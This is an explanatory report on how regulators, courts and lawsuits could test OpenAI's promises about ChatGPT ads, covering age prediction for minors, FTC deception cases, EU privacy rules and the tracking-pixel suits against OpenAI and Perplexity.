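OpenAI could use its own logs, if it still has them, to count the ads shown to accounts before their age category changed. The share of minors it identifies is harder to measure because that requires knowing users' true ages. The ages Persona has verified are a poor sample, since many come from adults trying to leave teen mode. A better source would be a random group of users who agree to verify their age for a study, or a panel of families who let an independent auditor look up their accounts.

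Audits in California may eventually reveal some of this. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that under Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, companies whose companion chatbots are accessible to children must commission independent child-safety audits, the first by January 2029, and publish summaries. But a high-level summary might not include error rates. The law also allows clearly labeled, age-appropriate contextual ads to children, so OpenAI's promise goes further than the law. Common Sense Media found that promise in OpenAI's help articles but not in its privacy and legal documents.

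No regulator appears to have published a finding on whether minors see ads in ChatGPT.

### The cost of stricter prediction

OpenAI could miss fewer minors by classifying accounts as minors' on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults. Suppose the example also includes 100 million adult accounts, and the model wrongly classifies 2 percent of them as minors'. Teen mode would then include 2 million adults and 4.5 million minors, so nearly a third of its users would be adults.

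Suppose a stricter setting finds 98 percent of the minors but misclassifies 6 percent of the adults. The number of minors still eligible for ads would fall from 500,000 to 100,000, while the number of adults in the teen mode would rise from 2 million to 6 million. OpenAI would be restricting ten more adults for each additional minor it found. Even a very accurate model has this problem when adults greatly outnumber minors.

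Adults misclassified as teens have to accept the teen restrictions or send a selfie or an ID to Persona. When OpenAI announced its plans in 2025, it called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Adults who lack a suitable ID or don't want an outside company to examine their face may disagree.

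For ads alone, most of this burden is avoidable. OpenAI could stop showing ads in any account that has, say, at least a 10 percent chance of belonging to a minor, and apply the teen restrictions only when the probability is much higher. Adults whose accounts fall between the two thresholds would stop seeing ads but keep the full version of ChatGPT without having to prove their age. OpenAI would lose the advertising revenue from those accounts.

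## What privacy regulators and courts can compel

An ordinary tester can't get most of the records that would show whether OpenAI keeps its three promises. OpenAI holds the age labels, ad logs and contracts, while Meta and Google know what data they received from ChatGPT's pages. Regulators and courts can order companies to hand over such records and can punish those that broke their promises. But many cases end before anyone publicly establishes what happened.

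### How a broken promise becomes a deception case

The United States has no general federal privacy law that requires a chatbot company to keep conversations from advertisers. But if a company promises to do so, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can treat breaking that promise as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that leaked conversation titles by accident could still have deceived its users.

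The FTC also judges a claim by how ordinary people would understand it. If most users would think OpenAI's promise about advertisers covers Meta too, a narrower definition in a help article may not protect OpenAI.

An FTC investigation often starts with a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, data, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. Among many other things, the agency asked about a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. No FTC order against OpenAI appears to have followed.

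In a case about ads, the FTC could ask for the contracts under which Meta and Google received data, and for a record of every change to their tracking code's settings. It could also demand the sensitive-topic filter's error rates and the number of ads shown in accounts that OpenAI later reclassified as belonging to teenagers.

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. It sent such orders to OpenAI and several other chatbot companies in September 2025, mainly to learn how chatbots that act as companions affect children. It also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use or share information from conversations.

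The FTC generally can't seek a fine for a company's first deception unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier FTC order. A first case therefore usually ends with a 20-year order, and each later violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Twitter

Three settlements show how the FTC has handled promises like OpenAI's.

| Company | What it told users | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
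|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, drug discounts (2023) | It would never share personal health information with advertisers | It told Facebook, Google, Criteo and others about users' medicines and health conditions | $1.5 million |
| BetterHelp, online therapy (2023) | It would keep health information private, apart from limited uses such as counselling | It gave Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest email addresses, IP addresses and information from a health questionnaire | $7.8 million |
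| Twitter (2022) | It needed phone numbers and email addresses to secure accounts | It also used them to match people to advertisers' contact lists | $150 million |

GoodRx shared data partly through tracking pixels, as ChatGPT's page did in spring 2026. It also made lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as drugs for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them ads. The FTC could fine GoodRx because the company had also broken a rule requiring companies to notify people when their health data is disclosed without permission.

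BetterHelp hashed its users' email addresses before uploading them to Facebook. The FTC did not accept this as a safeguard, because BetterHelp knew that Facebook would match the hashes to Facebook users. A company that sends hashed emails to Google would have the same difficulty claiming that the hashes were anonymous.

Advertisers uploaded lists to Twitter, which looked for matches among phone numbers that people had provided for security. Twitter did not give those numbers to advertisers, but the FTC objected to the use itself because Twitter had given users a different reason for collecting them. OpenAI also matches advertisers' lists to its users. If it told people that it collected a phone number only to protect their account and then used the number for matching, the Twitter case would be a close precedent, even if no advertiser learned anything.

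GoodRx and BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. Both had to stop sharing health data for advertising and ask the recipients to delete what they had received. All three companies also had to set up privacy programmes and pay an outside assessor to examine them every two years for 20 years. The assessor reports to the FTC, and the public can usually see a report only by requesting it under freedom-of-information law, often in redacted form.

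Twitter's history is a reason not to rely too heavily on these assessments. In 2011, after earlier security failures, the FTC put the company under an order that required outside assessments every two years. Twitter misused the phone numbers from 2013 to 2019, while that order was in force, and the $150 million penalty was for violating it.

The FTC tried to fix this weakness after PwC's favourable reports on Facebook. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order and accepted a new one. Under the new order, assessors must gather facts and run tests themselves, and may not rely primarily on what management tells them. An order against a chatbot company could also specify the tests, for example by requiring the assessor to search outgoing data for seeded prompts.

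State attorneys general can bring deception cases too, and many state laws let them seek fines for a first offence. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out who was a child. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

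Both sides in these suits will need evidence about age prediction, including how often it fails, to argue over whether OpenAI tried hard enough to recognise children. The suits are not primarily about ads, but the same failure rates are needed to check the third promise.

### What European authorities can order

European regulators can act even if a company has not broken a promise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any personal data a company handles, and chatbot conversations contain a lot of it. A data protection authority can inspect a company's premises and equipment, audit its data processing, and order it to provide information. It can then order changes, ban the processing, or impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

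Italy used these powers against ChatGPT in March 2023, when its privacy authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until late April, by which time it had added privacy notices and an age check. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin is now responsible for users' data in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore leads most cross-border cases. Other authorities can object to its draft decisions and, in urgent cases, impose measures in their own countries for up to three months.

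Spain's authority, the AEPD, has asked for EU-level review, according to Rijo's October report on the IMDEA study of nine chatbots. One of the ways to request this under the GDPR is for a national authority to ask the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, for an opinion on a question that affects several countries. An opinion would make it harder for the authorities to apply the law differently, but it would not by itself compel OpenAI or any other company to produce logs. Ireland or another competent authority would have to open an investigation to do that. No decision following the Spanish request appears to have been published.

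Users in Europe can obtain some evidence without a regulator by asking a company for a copy of their personal data and for information about who received it. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must identify the recipients if asked, unless it cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. In those cases, it may name only categories of recipients. The company has one month to reply, and may take two more if the request is complex.

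A tester can combine this right with a browser recording. Suppose the recording shows that the title of a chat went to Google. The tester then asks OpenAI who received data from that account, what they received and why. If the reply leaves Google out, the recording contradicts it, and the tester can take both to a regulator. If the reply names Google as a service provider, the tester learns how OpenAI classifies Google, which the recording could not show. But OpenAI writes the reply itself, so a list that looks complete does not prove that no one else received data.

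The tester can ask the recipient the same question. Meta's account settings also have a page, "Your activity off Meta technologies", that lists the businesses that have sent it data about the user. A ChatGPT user can check whether OpenAI is on the list. The page gives only a summary, so an entry would show that OpenAI had sent Meta data about the user, but would not prove that the data included a title.

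### Legal grounds for ads in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads and on "legitimate interest" for contextual ads. Legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent if it has a good reason, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override people's rights. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI also relies on legitimate interest to measure ads and report the results to advertisers.

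OpenAI's caution about personalised ads follows Meta's long fight with European regulators. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* says Meta first argued that such ads were part of its contract with users. Regulators rejected this argument in January 2023 and fined Meta €390 million. Meta then claimed a legitimate interest, lost that argument too after a ruling by the EU's top court in July, and began asking users for consent.

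OpenAI launched only contextual ads in the region in August 2026, and does not appear to have announced personalised ones there since. Its policy already allows it to use past chats for ads where personalisation is available and the user has turned it on, and says users can withdraw their consent later. A European tester should therefore check the ad settings of a new account from time to time. If personalisation is already on, OpenAI would have a problem under the GDPR, because consent requires an active choice.

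No court or regulator has yet published a decision on OpenAI's legal basis for contextual ads. Meta's defeat does not settle the question, because Meta tracked people across its services and other websites, while a contextual ad depends on a single chat. But that chat can contain a diagnosis or a statement of religious belief, and a company that uses such specially protected data cannot rely on legitimate interest alone and needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent.

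This complicates the second promise, to keep ads away from sensitive topics. OpenAI's ad system has to analyse a chat about depression to determine that it should not show an ad there. OpenAI can argue that it processes the text to protect the user. A strict regulator might answer that an advertising system should not analyse the chat at all without explicit consent, in which case OpenAI could break European law even while keeping its promise.

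Cookies fall under a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive. It generally requires a site to get consent before storing information on a person's device or reading it back, unless the site can't fulfill the user's request without doing so. The law applies to tracking pixels that use cookies and to OpenAI's own __obi cookie. A recording made after a tester refuses all optional cookies can therefore be evidence of a breach, even if no conversation text left the browser.

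Consent must also be freely given. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at Arbor Law, told Digiday that people who do not want their data used for ads may feel pushed into a paid plan. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that large platforms should not normally offer only a choice between paying and accepting behavioural ads. OpenAI can partly answer this objection because people who refuse personalised ads can keep using the free plan with contextual ones. Its European policy also mentions a free version with no ads but more restrictions.

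The rules are stricter for teenagers. The minimum age for consenting to such data use without a parent is between 13 and 16, depending on the country. In Germany it is 16, so if OpenAI mistook a fourteen-year-old there for an adult, the teenager's agreement to personalised ads would not be valid consent.

### Which Digital Services Act duties bind ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act contains two bans that resemble OpenAI's promises. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. They also may not show profiling-based ads to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Both bans cover only profiling, so a contextual ad beside a chat about an illness could be legal under this act but still break OpenAI's promise.

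It is unclear whether either ban covers ChatGPT. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so the definition does not fit ordinary chatbot use well, though lawyers can argue about features such as shared chats.

The search function is a better fit for another category. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. At 45 million, the European Commission can designate a service as a "very large online search engine". Four months after a designation, the company would have to:

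- publish a searchable archive of its ads, with who paid for each one, how it was targeted and how many people it reached;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society.

The Commission could also inspect the company and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. These duties apply only after the Commission has designated the service, and it publishes a list of designated services.

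Designation as a search engine would help testers a great deal, but it would not trigger the two bans, which apply to online platforms. The archive also would not show which conversations the ads appeared beside. Researchers would have to request that information separately, and users' privacy would limit what they could get.

### The lawsuits over tracking code

Private lawsuits have dealt more directly with conversations and advertising companies. Plaintiffs filed three within six weeks of each other, all proposed class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position.

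| Case | Filed in 2026 | Federal court in California | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. Perplexity AI | 31 March | Northern District | The plaintiff withdrew the case on 1 May |
| Lim v. OpenAI | 5 May | Northern District | The plaintiff reportedly withdrew the case on 13 May |
| Couture v. OpenAI | 13 May | Southern District | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case |

In the Perplexity case, an anonymous Utah man said he had discussed taxes, investments and his family's finances with the chatbot. He alleged that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, adds that the alleged sharing included complete transcripts and continued in "Incognito" mode, which the complaint called a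 "sham".

Some of the alleged sharing ran between servers, through Meta's Conversions API and a similar Google tool, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Perplexity promettait d'être l'anti-Google avec son navigateur IA*. To prove these transfers, the plaintiff would have needed Perplexity's or the recipients' records. Meta responded that its rules prohibit sending it sensitive data. Perplexity said it had not received a lawsuit matching the description. The plaintiff withdrew the suit a month after filing it, before any ruling, and can sue again.

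Saje Lim's complaint against OpenAI was narrower. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Lim accused the company of sending queries and identifying information through Facebook's pixel and Google Analytics. According to p4sc4l's blog post *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, Lim withdrew the case on 13 May, the day Amargo Couture filed nearly the same claims in another court. ChatGPT wrote the post, so anyone who relies on it should check the court's docket.

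Couture says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances in a browser where she was usually logged in to Facebook and Google. Her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, supported the complaint with the captured request that carried a chat title to Meta. She accuses OpenAI of invading her privacy and of breaking the federal wiretap law and two sections of California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against telephone tapping. She wants to represent everyone in the United States who typed queries into ChatGPT's website.

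According to PPC Land, California's law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual harm if that is more. A million Californians with one violation each could claim $5 billion without proving that the leak harmed them.

### OpenAI's defence and the disputed points

OpenAI's main defence is consent. In July it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had accepted its privacy policy when she opened her account. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that the motion cited a passage telling users that their prompts go to vendors and service providers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in a filing on 19 August that it warns users in its terms of use and privacy policy that third parties may receive their prompts. OpenAI had asked for a hearing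 on 5 October, but no ruling appears to have been reported.

This defence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public assurances that it keeps conversations from advertisers and marketing partners, unless the third parties are only service providers. When the law firm made its recording in April, OpenAI's policy still limited vendors to using data on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI's argument is fairly strong if Meta received the title as a vendor and followed those instructions, but if Meta could use the title for its own advertising business, it is hard to see how Couture had agreed to that.

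Other judges have reached different conclusions about consent:

- In August 2026 a California judge found that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's Grok did not make its terms conspicuous enough, and refused to move a user's privacy case to Texas as those terms required (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*).
- In November another federal judge dismissed a case about prescriptions and Meta's pixel. The plaintiffs had conceded that they accepted Meta's own policies, which disclosed the tracking, according to Legal 500's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS APPLY* (2026).

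Couture has a Facebook account, so OpenAI may point to the November ruling. But Meta's customers had disputed what Meta received. Couture is suing OpenAI, which put the code on the page, and what OpenAI told her about its own sharing still matters.

The parties may also disagree about whether a chat's title counts as the contents of a communication. Federal law defines contents to include a message's substance and meaning, which favours Couture, since ChatGPT writes the title to summarise what the user asked. The captured title's subject, the Super Bowl, helps her less. A judge dismissed a case about Meta's pixel on the California Department of Motor Vehicles website because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing (Curley, *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*, 2026). Couture may therefore need evidence of titles from her own chats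 about health or money. In June a different judge let a wiretap claim proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts, where the plaintiff had alleged that Meta's pixel collected health information (Bloomberg Law, *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, 2026).

Timing could also weaken a wiretap claim. Wiretap laws generally cover messages intercepted in transit, and chatbots often send a chat's title to trackers only when the user returns to an old chat. OpenAI could argue that the conversation was no longer in transit by then. Couture says the transfer happened as the user entered a query. A recording that shows when each prompt and each request to Meta was sent would help determine who is right.

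Another weakness of the federal claim is that federal law generally permits interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. OpenAI was a party to the chats and installed the code itself. California requires consent from every party, so the state claims may outlast the federal one.

### What discovery could show

If Couture's case survives, both sides enter discovery, where each can demand evidence from the other. Her lawyers could ask OpenAI for its pixel settings, its contracts with Meta and Google, and the internal messages in which staff decided to remove the trackers. Meta and Google are not defendants, but her lawyers could use subpoenas to find out how many titles they received and what they did with them.

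A court can order an AI company to hand over millions of users' conversations. In a copyright case, news organisations and authors asked OpenAI for 120 million ChatGPT logs, and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A judge ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a second judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order restricts who may see the logs.

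Those logs cannot show whether ads stay away from sensitive topics, because OpenAI had not yet launched ads. A similar sample from later in 2026, with a record of the ads, would be far more informative than any outside test. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of 20 million randomly chosen chats concerned the user's own health. If none of those 200,000 chats had an ad, the upper limit on the ad rate in such chats would be 3 ÷ 200,000, or 0.0015 percent. But parties can demand only evidence relevant to their claims, and Couture has made no claim about where ads appear.

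### Why a settlement may leave the facts unconfirmed

The parties may settle before any of this evidence reaches a public courtroom. Companies usually pay without admitting anything, and documents exchanged in discovery often stay confidential. The terms of a class settlement become public because a judge has to approve them, but the judge decides whether the deal is fair to the class and does not have to determine what the tracking code sent.

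Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, sued, alleging that it had passed their health data to Meta and Google through code in the app. Flo and Google settled, so the case produced no verdict on their conduct. Meta went to trial, and in August 2025 a jury found that it had violated California's privacy law.

A win for OpenAI could leave the facts just as uncertain. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If the judge rules that Couture consented, the case could end without anyone deciding whether ChatGPT sent her titles to Meta. Such a ruling would not prove that OpenAI had kept conversations private.

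Newer lawsuits may produce evidence on related questions. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September 2026 two users accused OpenAI of misleading them about privacy because outside companies review millions of chats. That case concerns sharing chats with reviewers, not advertisers. In October a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

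Perplexity also faces a new case from users of its Comet browser, who say it recorded the addresses of websites they visited even after they had switched this collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. In September 2025, a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million in a similar case, and Google has appealed. ChatGPT users could bring a similar claim if it kept using their old chats for ads after they had turned off "Past chats and memory".

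### Rules aimed at chatbot ads

So far, lawmakers have done little about ads in general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies with questions about advertising, including its effects on young users, but a letter from a single senator does not oblige them to answer. California's Adam's Law addresses ads to children in companion chatbots but permits contextual ones.

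Utah has gone further for mental-health chatbots. A 2025 law bars their providers from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present it. The law restricts the use of conversations as well as their disclosure, so OpenAI could not run its system for choosing ads in a chatbot the law covers. The law would cover ChatGPT, a general assistant, only if OpenAI offered it as a therapist or users could reasonably take it for one.

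Another California bill could make it harder to bring private lawsuits over trackers. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* explains that, if the bill is enacted, only the state's attorney general could bring certain online tracking claims under one section of the 1967 privacy law. That section covers devices that record whom a person contacts. The bill would leave Couture's claims in place because they rely on other sections, which cover the contents of communications.
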